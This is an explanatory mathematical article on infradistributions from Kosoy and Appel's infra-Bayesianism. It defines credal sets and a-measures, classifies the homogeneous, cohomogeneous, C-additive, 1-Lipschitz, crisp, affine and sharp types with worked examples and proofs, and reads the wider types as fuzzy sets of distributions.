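# Types of infradistribution, from crisp to general

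## What is an infradistribution?

An infradistribution is a generalisation of the probability distribution that represents belief under uncertainty. A probability distribution gives every payoff function (a rule that attaches a number to each possible outcome) an average value, while an infradistribution gives it the lowest average value that the belief allows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced infradistributions in August 2020 in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. They are the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of how an agent can learn and decide when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The types of infradistribution, such as crisp, homogeneous and cohomogeneous, differ in the beliefs they can express.

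### Credal sets and the worst case

Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and an observer knows only that between 30 and 45 are red. The probability p of drawing red is then between 0.30 and 0.45, an interval Kosoy used as an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A Bayesian would put a prior on the interval and average over it, and a uniform prior gives p = 0.375. Alternatively, the observer can take the whole interval as their belief, without assigning probabilities to the values in it. Uncertainty that can't be reduced to a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

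A payoff f on this urn consists of two numbers, f(red) and f(black), and its expected value is p·f(red) + (1 − p)·f(black). The worst-case expectation of f is the lowest expected value over the interval, which is always reached at an endpoint because the expected value is linear in p.

| Payoff on red | Payoff on black | Expected value at p = 0.30 | Expected value at p = 0.45 | Worst-case expectation |
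|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third bet is the sum of the first two, but its value is 1 while theirs add up to 0.85. This is because different distributions are worst for different bets. The first bet does worst when the urn has few red balls and the second when it has many, so no single urn is worst for both. Ordinary expected values always add up exactly, whereas the worst-case expectation of a combined bet can be higher than the sum of the separate worst-case expectations, but never lower.

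The credal set generalizes the interval. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, and credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. "Closed" means that the set contains its limit points. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. Requiring convexity doesn't change any worst-case expectation. For example, if an observer knows that p is either at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, the set of possible values lacks the mixture p = 0.5. Adding it leaves every worst-case expectation the same, because the expected value at 0.5 is the average of the values at 0.25 and 0.75 and so cannot be lower than both.

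The decision rule for a belief of this kind is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expectation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], the second with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.8], and an unknown mechanism may reset both probabilities before every pull. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the rule picks the second arm and guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, but one whose prior is concentrated at a corner of the allowed region where the first arm is better would pick the first. The intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

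### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted such beliefs

Guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that this assumption fails for any agent acting in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself, and possibly more complex agents, and no agent can hold a complete model of something bigger than itself. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A Bayesian assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimated probability of heads never settles. It keeps swinging between roughly 2/3 and 1/3, and at the end of each run it favours the side that just came up, although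 the next run consists entirely of the other side. A credal set lets the learner hold a hypothesis about only part of the world. For a sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions under which that is certain. It places no restriction on the odd bits, which could even follow a pattern that no computer could generate.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy answers the objection that an agent using worst-case reasoning would spend its life preparing for disasters such as meteors. The agent still has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, each of them a set, and takes the worst case only within each one. The pessimism therefore covers what a hypothesis leaves open, and evidence can still favour a more informative hypothesis. Pessimism can still worsen performance, however. In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave two arms success rates of 0.3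 and 0.7, and in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gave a reward of −1000. Their infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of a risky world unspecified. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret (the shortfall against an agent that knows the true world) was 9.6, against 609.6 for a Bayesian who had put that chance at 1%. When only 1% were risky, it was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the right prior.

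### A-measures

Credal sets are the simplest infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel went beyond them chiefly because they wanted a rule for updating on observations that keeps later choices in line with earlier plans. The extra ingredient is the a-measure, short for affine measure. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a mass that scales it, and b ≥ 0 is a guaranteed payoff. Writing μ(f) for the expected value of f under μ, the a-measure values f at

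λμ(f) + b.

A game illustrates where the numbers λ and b come from. A player flips a fair coin. On heads, the player draws from an urn with colour probabilities μ and receives f. On tails, the player receives 0.6 without drawing. Before the flip, the game's expected value is ½μ(f) + 0.3, which is the value that the a-measure (½μ, 0.3) gives to f. The mass λ = ½ is the probability of reaching the draw, and the constant b = 0.3 is the contribution from tails, which does not depend on f. Kosoy gives Filan the same interpretation, in which the multiplier tracks the prior probability of ending up in the present branch and the constant tracks the expected utility of the branches that did not happen.

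With a single a-measure, the two numbers don't change how payoffs are ranked, since ½μ(f) + 0.3 gives the same ranking as μ(f). They start to matter when the belief contains several a-measures. Suppose the player also thinks it possible that the draw happens with probability only ¼, from an urn with colour probabilities ν, and that the remaining cases pay 2/3 on average. This second possibility is the a-measure (¼ν, 0.5), and the worst-case value of f is now the smaller of ½μ(f) + 0.3 and ¼ν(f) + 0.5. If μ(f) and ν(f) have the same value x, the first is smaller when x is below 0.8 and the second is smaller when x is above 0.8. Which possibility is worse for the player therefore depends on the draw's expected payoff, and μ and ν don't determine it without the two numbers.

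For a set H of a-measures the general formula is

h(f) = inf { λμ(f) + b : (λμ, b) in H },

where "inf", the infimum, is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever a minimum exists.

### Which sets qualify

A set H of a-measures is an infradistribution when it meets five conditions.

1. H is convex.
2. H is closed.
3. H is closed under raising b: if (λμ, b) belongs to H, so does (λμ, b′) for every b′ > b.
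4. The measures λμ that occur in H, with their b terms ignored, all lie inside some compact set of measures.
5. H is normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the payoffs that are constantly 0 and constantly 1.

The first three conditions don't change any value h(f), because adding mixtures, limits, or copies of existing points with a larger guaranteed payoff cannot lower an infimum. We add all these points so that each belief has one standard set, and two sets that give every payoff the same value are the same set.

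The fourth condition puts a ceiling on λ and, when there are infinitely many outcomes, also stops the probability from shifting to ever more distant outcomes without limit. For example, complete ignorance about a natural number, meaning the set of all distributions on 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, is not an infradistribution. The set contains certainty of 0, certainty of 1, certainty of 2 and so on, and this sequence approaches no distribution. Complete ignorance about a natural number between 0 and 1,000 is an infradistribution.

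Normalisation is the counterpart of the rule that probabilities sum to 1. The constant payoff 0 is worth λ·0 + b = b at each point, so h(0) = 0 requires a point with b = 0. The constant payoff 1 is worth λ + b, so h(1) = 1 requires that every point have λ + b ≥ 1 and that some point reach equality. A set that fails these conditions can usually be rescaled by subtracting h(0) from every b and then dividing every λ and every b by h(1) − h(0). In the game above, h(0) = 0.3 and h(1) is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.75, so the divisor is 0.45. The two a-measures become (10/9·μ, 0) and (5/9·ν, 4/9), whose sums λ + b are 10/9 and 1. Rescaling preserves the ranking of payoffs, but here it raises one λ above 1, so from here on λ is a relative weight and not literally a probability. Rescaling is impossible when h(0) = h(1), because the divisor is zero. The worst case then gives the agent the same amount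 whether the payoff is 0 or 1. Bayesian conditioning similarly fails on an event of probability zero.

### The same belief as a functional

An infradistribution has a second form, in which the set disappears and only the function h remains. A function that takes payoff functions as its inputs is a functional, and h is one with the following properties:

- it is monotone, so a payoff that is at least as high everywhere has at least as high a value;
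- it is concave, so the value of a mixture of two payoffs is at least the mixture of their values, as with the bets on the urn;
- it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1;
- it is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant L exists such that changing the payoff by at most ε changes h by at most Lε;
- for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that two payoffs that agree on it differ in value by at most ε times the largest gap between them.

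The last two properties together play the same role as the fourth condition on sets. Every H that meets the five conditions yields such an h, and every such h comes from exactly one H, which consists of all a-measures with λμ(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. The set and the functional therefore carry the same information. This correspondence is a case of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis. Kosoy told Filan that the functional form is more elegant. On this view, a probability distribution is a linear functional that gives the expected value of each payoff. Replacing linearity with concavity and keeping the other properties gives infradistributions.

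In the set description, most points of H are there only because the third condition requires them. A minimal point is an a-measure in H whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. Every other point has the same λμ as some minimal point and a larger b, so the infimum over the minimal points alone gives the same h. The minimal points of a credal set are the pairs (μ, 0) with μ in the set. The types of infradistribution differ in the conditions they place on the λ and b of their minimal points.

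In their computer implementation, Aryal and colleagues store only the minimal points that are not mixtures of others, just as a polygon's corners are enough to describe it. For the urn with 30 to 45 red balls, these points are p = 0.30 and p = 0.45.

### An example on two outcomes

Let the outcomes be 0 and 1, and let

h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)).

The constant payoff 0 gives min(0, 0) = 0 and the constant payoff 1 gives min(3, 1) = 1, so h is normalised. Raising f(0) or f(1) never lowers h, and h is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions. A payoff of 0.2 on outcome 0 and 0.9 on outcome 1 has the value min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6.

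The corresponding set comes from two a-measures, both with b = 0. One puts mass 3 on outcome 0 and the other puts mass 1 on outcome 1. The minimal points are their mixtures, which have mass 3t on outcome 0 and 1 − t on outcome 1, for t between 0 and 1. The total mass λ = 1 + 2t runs from 1 to 3, so λ + b ≥ 1 always holds, with equality at t = 0. At t = ¼ both outcomes have mass 0.75, which is a fair coin scaled by λ = 1.5. The a-measure with mass 1 on outcome 0, no mass on outcome 1 and b = 0 is not in the set. Every member of H must give each payoff f a value of at least h(f), but this one gives the payoff f(0) = 1, f(1) = 10 a value of 1, while h(f) = 3.

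With negative payoffs, the value can be lower than a payoff the agent is certain to receive. For example, the constant payoff −1 has the value min(−3, −1) = −3. No credal set gives this result, because a constant's expected value under any probability distribution is the constant itself.

### Two versions from 2020

Whether such a case can arise depends on the version of the definition. Kosoy and Appel's technical post of August 2020 allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1, on compact spaces of outcomes. Its sets also included signed measures, which may put negative mass on some outcomes, provided that b is large enough to compensate. For example, mass −0.2 on an outcome together with b = 0.2 is worth 0.2 − 0.2f, which is never negative when f is at most 1 but is −0.2 when f = 2. Their follow-up of December 2020 allowed all bounded continuous payoffs, so it had to exclude signed measures, leaving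 the plain a-measures described above. It also extended the definition to Polish spaces of outcomes, which include the natural numbers and the real line.

The wider December definition separates some beliefs that the narrower August definition treats as the same. On a single outcome, h(f) = f and h(f) = min(f, 1.5f) agree for every payoff between 0 and 1, so under the August definition they are one belief. At f = −1 they give −1 and −1.5, so under the December definition they are two. Appel conceded that this extra detail is unnecessary for anyone whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that fixing h(1) = 1 becomes somewhat arbitrary once 1 is no longer the best possible payoff. The deciding reason for the December version was that several ways of combining two infradistributions into one work properly only there. Appel had spent a month trying to make them work in the August version before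 giving up.

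## What are the types, and how do they fit together?

Kosoy and Appel classify infradistributions by the mass λ and guaranteed payoff b of their minimal points. Each minimal point (λμ, b) can be plotted as a dot on a plane, with λ on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The homogeneous, cohomogeneous, C-additive, 1-Lipschitz and crisp types each correspond to a line, a strip or a single spot on this plane, and an infradistribution belongs to a type when all its dots lie there. Affine and sharp infradistributions are special kinds of crisp infradistribution. The original posts usually spell two of the names "homogenous" and "cohomogenous".

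### Where the dots can lie

Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1 at every point, so no dot lies below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). It also requires at least one dot on that line and at least one on the horizontal axis. A single dot can lie on both only at (1, 0), where they meet. A minimal point there is an ordinary probability distribution with no guaranteed payoff.

The coin-and-urn game from the previous section gives a belief that belongs to none of the named types. After rescaling, its two a-measures were (10/9·μ, 0) and (5/9·ν, 4/9), so their dots lie at about (1.11, 0) and (0.56, 0.44). Mixing two a-measures mixes their λ and b in the same proportions, so the remaining minimal points fill the segment between these dots. The segment crosses λ = 1 at b = 0.09 and misses the corner. If μ is certain of outcome 0 and ν is certain of outcome 1, the functional is h(f) = min(10/9·f(0), 5/9·f(1)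 + 4/9).

The conditions apply only to minimal points, because copies of those points with a larger b would break a condition such as b = 0. The plane also leaves out μ, so two beliefs can have the same dots but assign quite different probabilities to the outcomes.

### Homogeneous and cohomogeneous beliefs

An infradistribution is homogeneous when every minimal point has b = 0. Its dots lie on the horizontal axis, at the corner or to the right of it. The matching equation is

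h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0,

so doubling every payoff doubles the value. To derive the equation from the condition, note that a minimal point with b = 0 values af at λμ(af) = a·λμ(f). The lowest of these numbers over all minimal points is a times the lowest λμ(f).

The belief h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)) from the previous section is homogeneous, with dots running from (1, 0) to (3, 0). Doubling the earlier payoff of 0.2 on outcome 0 and 0.9 on outcome 1 doubles its value from 0.6 to min(1.2, 1.8) = 1.2. Adding 1 to the original payoff, however, gives min(3.6, 1.9) = 1.9 instead of 1.6. A homogeneous belief amounts to a set of measures whose total masses may differ, and Kosoy and Appel suggest it for someone who accepts such measures but objects to a guaranteed payoff.

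An infradistribution is cohomogeneous when every minimal point has λ + b = 1. Its dots lie on the sloping line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its equation is

h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for every a ≥ 0.

A minimal point with λ + b = 1 assigns 1 + af the value λ + aλμ(f) + b = 1 + aλμ(f). If m is the lowest value of λμ(f) over the minimal points, then h(1 + af) = 1 + am. Setting a = 1 gives m = h(1 + f) − 1, and substituting this for m gives h(1 + af) = 1 + a(h(1 + f) − 1).

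The equation is easier to read in terms of shortfalls. If 1 is the best possible payoff, an outcome that pays 0.8 has a shortfall of 0.2, and a belief worth 0.6 has a shortfall of 0.4. Cohomogeneity means that doubling the shortfall of every outcome doubles the shortfall of the value. Take

h(f) = min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½),

whose dots run from (1, 0) to (½, ½). A payoff of 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1 is worth min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. Doubling the shortfalls, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.6, turns the payoff into 0.6 and −0.6, which is worth min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2. The shortfall of the value has gone from 0.4 to 0.8. Later work that counts losses instead of payoffs accordingly calls these same beliefs homogeneous.

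In a cohomogeneous belief, λ and b are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. With probability λ, an outcome is drawn from μ. With probability b, there is no draw and the agent receives the payoff 1, a case Kosoy and Appel call "Nirvana". In the example, the a-measure (½, ½) describes a ½ chance of Nirvana and a ½ chance of outcome 1.

Both equations mean that h changes at a constant rate along every straight path from a particular constant payoff. That payoff is 0 for a homogeneous belief and 1 for a cohomogeneous belief. Normalisation fixes the value of h at both of these payoffs.

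### C-additive and 1-Lipschitz beliefs

An infradistribution is C-additive when every minimal point has λ = 1. The dots lie on the vertical line above the corner, and a constant can be pulled out of the expectation:

h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every real number c.

The value of c + f at a minimal point with λ = 1 is μ(c + f) + b = c + μ(f) + b, so adding c to the payoff adds c to every number over which the infimum is taken.

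For example, h(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3) is C-additive, with dots from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3). Because of the b term, outcome 1 lowers the value only when f(1) is more than 0.3 below f(0). If f(0) = 0.8 and f(1) = 0.2, the value is 0.5. Adding 1 to both payoffs gives 1.5, as the equation requires. Doubling the original payoffs gives min(1.6, 0.7) = 0.7 instead of 1.0, because the b term stays at 0.3. Every minimal point of a C-additive belief is a probability distribution together with a guaranteed payoff.

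The simpler equation h(c) = c defines the same type, even though it only concerns constant payoffs. Every point of H gives the constant c a value of at least h(c) = c, so λc + b ≥ c for every real number c. If λ were above 1, a sufficiently negative c would violate this, and if λ were below 1, a sufficiently large c would. Hence λ = 1.

A belief is 1-Lipschitz when every minimal point has λ ≤ 1, so its dots lie in the vertical strip between λ = 0 and λ = 1, on or above the sloping line. The matching condition on h is an inequality:

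changing the payoff by at most ε changes h by at most ε.

If f changes by at most ε, then λμ(f) + b changes by at most λε at each minimal point. When every minimal point has λ ≤ 1, each of these values changes by at most ε, so their infimum does too. In general, the smallest Lipschitz constant of h is the largest λ among the minimal points. For the homogeneous belief h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)) it is 3, and raising f(0) from 0 to 0.1 while f(1) stays at 10 raises h(f) from 0 to 0.3.

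Kosoy and Appel suggest the type for someone who accepts guaranteed payoffs but can't interpret a mass above 1. A mass below 1 has a natural reading, as in the coin-and-urn game, where it was the probability that the draw takes place at all. An example that is 1-Lipschitz and nothing more specific is

h(f) = min(f(0), ½f(1) + ¾),

with dots from (1, 0) to (½, ¾). The second dot lies above the sloping line and to the left of λ = 1, so the belief is neither cohomogeneous nor C-additive. It values the constant 1 at 1 but the constant 2 at min(2, 1.75) = 1.75.

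That discrepancy appears only outside the range from 0 to 1. Every 1-Lipschitz belief has h(c) = c for c between 0 and 1, because h must rise from 0 to 1 over that range and can't rise faster than c. Under Kosoy and Appel's August 2020 definition, which admitted only payoffs between 0 and 1, h(c) = c was therefore a much weaker requirement than h(c + f) = c + h(f). The cohomogeneous example above satisfies the first equation but not the second. It assigns 0.5 to the payoff that is 0.5 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1, but when 0.5 is added on both outcomes, it assigns 0.75 instead of 1. The two equations define the same type only when payoffs can be arbitrarily large and arbitrarily negative.

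### Crisp beliefs

An infradistribution is crisp when every minimal point has λ = 1 and b = 0. All its dots coincide at the corner. The equation combines rescaling with adding a constant:

h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every real number c and every a ≥ 0.

The expected value of c + af under each minimal point μ is μ(c + af) = c + aμ(f), and the infimum of these values is c + a·h(f).

The minimal points of a crisp belief form a credal set. With infinitely many outcomes, the credal set must also be compact, which is why complete ignorance about a natural number doesn't qualify. For example, suppose the probability of outcome 1 can be anywhere in [0.2, 0.6], and the payoff f is 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1. The expected value of f is 0.68 when the probability is 0.2 and 0.44 when it is 0.6, so h(f) = 0.44. Doubling the payoff and adding 1 gives 2.6 and 1.4, and the value becomes 0.4 ×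 2.6 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.88, which equals 1 + 2 × 0.44.

This equation is useful whenever rewards arrive over time. Rewards already received are a constant and the discount on future rewards is a factor, so an agent with a crisp belief can ignore both and evaluate only the rewards still to come.

A credal set also has a highest expected value for each payoff f, which equals −h(−f). The lowest expected values are the lower previsions of Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which Aryal and colleagues count among the standard foundations for reasoning with imprecise probabilities. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses "crisp" for credal sets and covers the more general objects, which it calls contributions and supracontributions, in its fifth part.

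### From the equations back to the points

The derivations so far go from a condition on the minimal points to an equation, but the equations also imply the conditions. Kosoy and Appel's proof appendix, *LBIT Proofs 1*, shows this by contradiction for the homogeneous and cohomogeneous types. It supposes that a minimal point breaks the condition. The Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees a flat boundary between suitable convex sets, then gives another point that assigns no payoff a higher value and some payoffs a lower one, so the original point was not minimal.

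A shorter argument uses a fact from the previous section: H contains every a-measure that values each payoff f at h(f) or more. Suppose h(af) = a·h(f), and take any point (λμ, b) in H. It must value af at no less than h(af), so

aλμ(f) + b ≥ a·h(f).

Dividing by a gives λμ(f) + b/a ≥ h(f), and as a grows, b/a goes to 0, leaving λμ(f) ≥ h(f). Since this holds for every f, the a-measure (λμ, 0) also belongs to H. A minimal point therefore has b = 0.

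The cohomogeneous case follows the same steps with the payoff 1 + af. The inequality is now

λ + aλμ(f) + b ≥ 1 − a + a·h(1 + f),

and dividing by a and letting a grow leaves λμ(f) ≥ h(1 + f) − 1. Adding λ + (1 − λ), which equals 1, to both sides gives λμ(1 + f) + (1 − λ) ≥ h(1 + f). Every payoff can be written as 1 + f, so (λμ, 1 − λ) belongs to H. The b of a minimal point is then at most 1 − λ, while normalisation makes it at least 1 − λ.

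For the 1-Lipschitz type, constant payoffs are enough to show that λ ≤ 1. The inequality gives h(−t) ≥ −t for every t > 0, so every point of H must satisfy b − λt ≥ −t, which fails for large t if λ > 1. The crisp equation includes the C-additive equation (a = 1) and the homogeneous equation (c = 0) as special cases, so it forces both λ = 1 and b = 0.

### Which types imply which

Any two of the horizontal axis, the sloping line and the vertical line λ = 1 meet only at the corner (1, 0). A crisp belief is therefore homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive, and a belief that belongs to any two of these types is crisp.

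The sloping line and the vertical line lie inside the strip λ ≤ 1, so cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs are always 1-Lipschitz. The horizontal axis leaves the strip to the right of the corner, and a homogeneous belief can have any Lipschitz constant from 1 upwards. A belief that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz has b = 0 and λ ≤ 1. Normalisation also requires λ ≥ 1, so λ = 1 and the belief is crisp.

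Every belief of a named type has at least one dot at the corner, (1, 0). Normalisation requires a dot on the horizontal axis with λ ≥ 1, and in a 1-Lipschitz belief that dot also has λ ≤ 1. Normalisation also requires a dot on the sloping line, and in a homogeneous belief that dot has b = 0. The remaining types are special cases of these two. A belief with no ordinary probability distribution among its minimal points, such as the one in the coin-and-urn game, therefore belongs to no named type.

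The missing corner affects the value of guaranteed payoffs. If a belief has an ordinary distribution μ among its minimal points, then h(f) ≤ μ(f), so the value of a payoff f never exceeds the maximum of f. In the rescaled coin-and-urn game, a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 is worth min(0.56, 0.72) = 0.56. This is consistent with normalisation, which fixes only the values of 0 and 1. In the original game, a guaranteed 0.5 was worth 0.55, which is more than halfway between 0.3 and 0.75, the values of 0 and 1.

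### Affine and sharp beliefs

Since all crisp beliefs have the same dot, any finer division of them has to refer to the distributions in the credal set. Kosoy added the affine type after the others. A crisp belief is affine when its credal set is the intersection of a closed affine subspace with the set of all probability distributions. With finitely many outcomes, this means the credal set contains exactly the distributions that satisfy some list of linear equations.

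Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow balls, and an observer knows only that exactly a third are red. The equation p(red) = 1/3 defines the credal set, and

h(f) = ⅓·f(red) + ⅔·min(f(black), f(yellow)).

Payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three colours are worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The statement "red is twice as likely as black" also gives an affine belief, while "at least a third are red" gives a crisp belief that isn't affine, because the statement is an inequality.

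Kosoy describes an affine belief as closed under extrapolation as well as mixing. A mixture of two distributions gives them nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An extrapolation allows one weight to be negative, and the belief must contain the result whenever it is still a probability distribution. The interval [0.2, 0.6] is not closed under extrapolation, because weights of −0.5 on 0.2 and 1.5 on 0.6 give −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, a valid probability outside the interval.

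A crisp belief is sharp when its credal set consists of all the distributions that put their whole probability on some compact set C of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, C can be any nonempty set. The functional is

h(f) = the lowest value of f on C.

An average over C can't be lower than the lowest value on C, and the distribution that puts probability 1 on the worst outcome has exactly that average. A sharp belief represents knowing that the outcome is in C and nothing more. If the observer of the three-colour urn knows only that the next ball will not be yellow, payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.3 for yellow, are worth 0.6.

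Every sharp belief is affine, since the equation "the probability outside C is 0" defines its credal set. An ordinary probability distribution, which is a credal set with a single member, is also affine, because equations can fix the probability of every event. A distribution is sharp only when it puts probability 1 on one outcome.

With two outcomes, a credal set is a closed interval of values for the probability of outcome 1, and all the possibilities fit in a short table.

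| Interval for the probability of outcome 1 | Crisp | Affine | Sharp | Ordinary distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0.5] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0.4, 0.4] | yes | yes | no | yes |
| [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [0, 0] or [1, 1] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An affine belief on two outcomes is either a single distribution or complete ignorance, because a linear equation in one unknown has no solution, one solution or every number as a solution. Other affine beliefs are possible only with three or more outcomes.

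The next table collects the definitions. The examples concern outcomes 0 and 1, except for the affine one.

| Type | Condition on the minimal points | Condition on h | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | λ + b ≥ 1, with equality somewhere, and b = 0 somewhere | the general properties only | min(10/9·f(0), 5/9·f(1) + 4/9) |
| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | a change of at most ε in f changes h by at most ε | min(f(0), ½f(1) + ¾) |
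| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) | min(3f(0), f(1)) |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3) |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | the interval [0.2, 0.6] |
| Affine | crisp, and the credal set is all the solutions of linear equations | h(f) is the lowest μ(f) among the solutions | ⅓·f(red) + ⅔·min(f(black), f(yellow)) |
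| Sharp | crisp, and the credal set is all distributions on C | h(f) is the lowest value of f on C | min(f(0), f(1)) |
| Ordinary distribution | a single minimal point (μ, 0) | h(f + g) = h(f) + h(g) | 0.6·f(0) + 0.4·f(1) |

### Sharp beliefs as extreme points

In ordinary probability theory, a distribution that is certain of one outcome is never a mixture of two different distributions, and with finitely many outcomes every distribution is a mixture of these certain ones. Kosoy and Appel regard sharp beliefs as their counterpart among crisp beliefs. Their appendix proves that every sharp belief is an extreme point of the crisp beliefs, meaning that it isn't a mixture of two different crisp beliefs. The mixture of two credal sets with weights p and 1 − p contains every combination pα + (1 − p)β with α from the first set and β from the second.

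The proof assumes that the sharp belief on C is a mixture of credal sets A and B, with both weights positive. If either set contained a distribution with some probability outside C, mixing it with any member of the other would leave some probability outside C, which the sharp belief excludes. So all members of A and B are distributions on C. For any outcome x in C, certainty of x belongs to the mixture, and it can arise only by mixing certainty of x with itself, so it belongs to both A and B. Since credal sets are closed and convex, A and B each contain every distribution on C, so both equal the sharp belief.

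With two outcomes, every crisp belief is a mixture of sharp beliefs. The interval [l, u] for the probability of outcome 1 is the mixture with weight l on certainty of outcome 1, 1 − u on certainty of outcome 0 and u − l on complete ignorance. For example, [0.2, 0.6] has weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the probability of outcome 1 is at least 0.2 and at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. For a payoff of 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1, the mixture gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which matches the earlier calculation.

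Kosoy and Appel wrote that the sharp beliefs were almost certainly not the only extreme points, and an example with three outcomes confirms this. Consider the affine belief "black and yellow are equally likely" about the three-colour urn. Its credal set is a segment that runs from certainty of red to an even split between black and yellow. If it were a mixture of credal sets A and B, both would have to contain certainty of red and lie on the same line as the segment, since otherwise the mixture would include points off that line. Neither can extend beyond the even split, because red would have a negative probability there. The mixture reaches the even split only if both A and B do, so both equal the original segment. The belief is therefore an extreme point, but it isn't sharp, because it allows black but excludes certainty of black.

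## What can the wider types say that a set of probabilities cannot?

In the comments on the introductory post of the infra-Bayesianism sequence, a reader objected to a-measures. Someone who holds a credal set claims that the true distribution is in the set, but it is harder to see what someone who holds a set of a-measures is claiming about the world. The reader thought some aspect of reality ought to determine which a-measures belong in the set, because otherwise one is only picking a set that rationalises a particular way of behaving.

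Kosoy replied that a belief gives guarantees about expected payoff. Suppose an agent with a crisp belief picks a payoff f with value v = h(f). The agent's expected payoff is at least v if the true distribution is in the credal set, and otherwise the belief guarantees nothing. A wider belief also gives a lower bound on the expected payoff, but the bound varies with the true distribution. Kosoy therefore thinks of wider beliefs as fuzzy sets of distributions, where each member belongs to a degree, usually a number between 0 and 1. Membership in a crisp set is all or nothing.

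### From guarantees to grades

Let μ be the true distribution, and suppose that H contains (λμ, b) with λ > 0. Every point of H gives f a value of at least v, so λμ(f) + b ≥ v, and hence

μ(f) ≥ (v − b)/λ.

In a crisp belief, λ = 1 and b = 0, so the bound is v itself. In each of the three intermediate types, one number per distribution determines how much weaker than v the bound is, and that number gives the grade.

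For a homogeneous belief, b = 0, so the bound is v/λ and the natural grade is 1/λ. A distribution with grade ½ has half the guarantee of one with grade 1. Normalisation requires λ ≥ 1, so no grade exceeds 1. If the same μ occurs with several masses and payoffs are nonnegative, the smallest mass gives the strongest bound. In the belief h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)), a distribution that gives outcome 1 probability p has λ = 3/(1 + 2p) and grade (1 + 2p)/3. The grade rises from 1/3 when outcome 0 is certain to 1 when outcome 1 is certain.

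For a cohomogeneous belief b = 1 − λ, and the bound is easier to read as a limit on the shortfall from the best payoff, 1:

1 − μ(f) ≤ (1 − v)/λ.

The grade is λ. A distribution with grade ½ allows twice the shortfall.

For a C-additive belief, λ = 1 and the bound is v − b. For a given v, the bound depends only on b, so the grade can be any decreasing function of b that equals 1 at b = 0, such as 1/(1 + b).

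The next table gives the guarantees for the previous section's examples and for the credal set in which p lies in [0.2, 0.6].

| Belief | Payoff on outcomes 0 and 1 | Value | Guarantee if p = 0 | Guarantee if p = ½ | Guarantee if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp: p in [0.2, 0.6] | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.44 | none | 0.44 | none |
| Homogeneous: min(3f(0), f(1)) | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
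| Cohomogeneous: min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C-additive: min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Kosoy adds that these fuzzy sets must satisfy some counterpart of convexity, which follows from the convexity of H. If a C-additive belief contains (μ, b) and (ν, c), it also contains the point halfway between them, so the even mixture of μ and ν needs a guaranteed payoff of at most the average of b and c. The mixture's grade is therefore at least as high as the lower of the grades of μ and ν. The same holds for the homogeneous and cohomogeneous types, with weights adjusted for the different masses.

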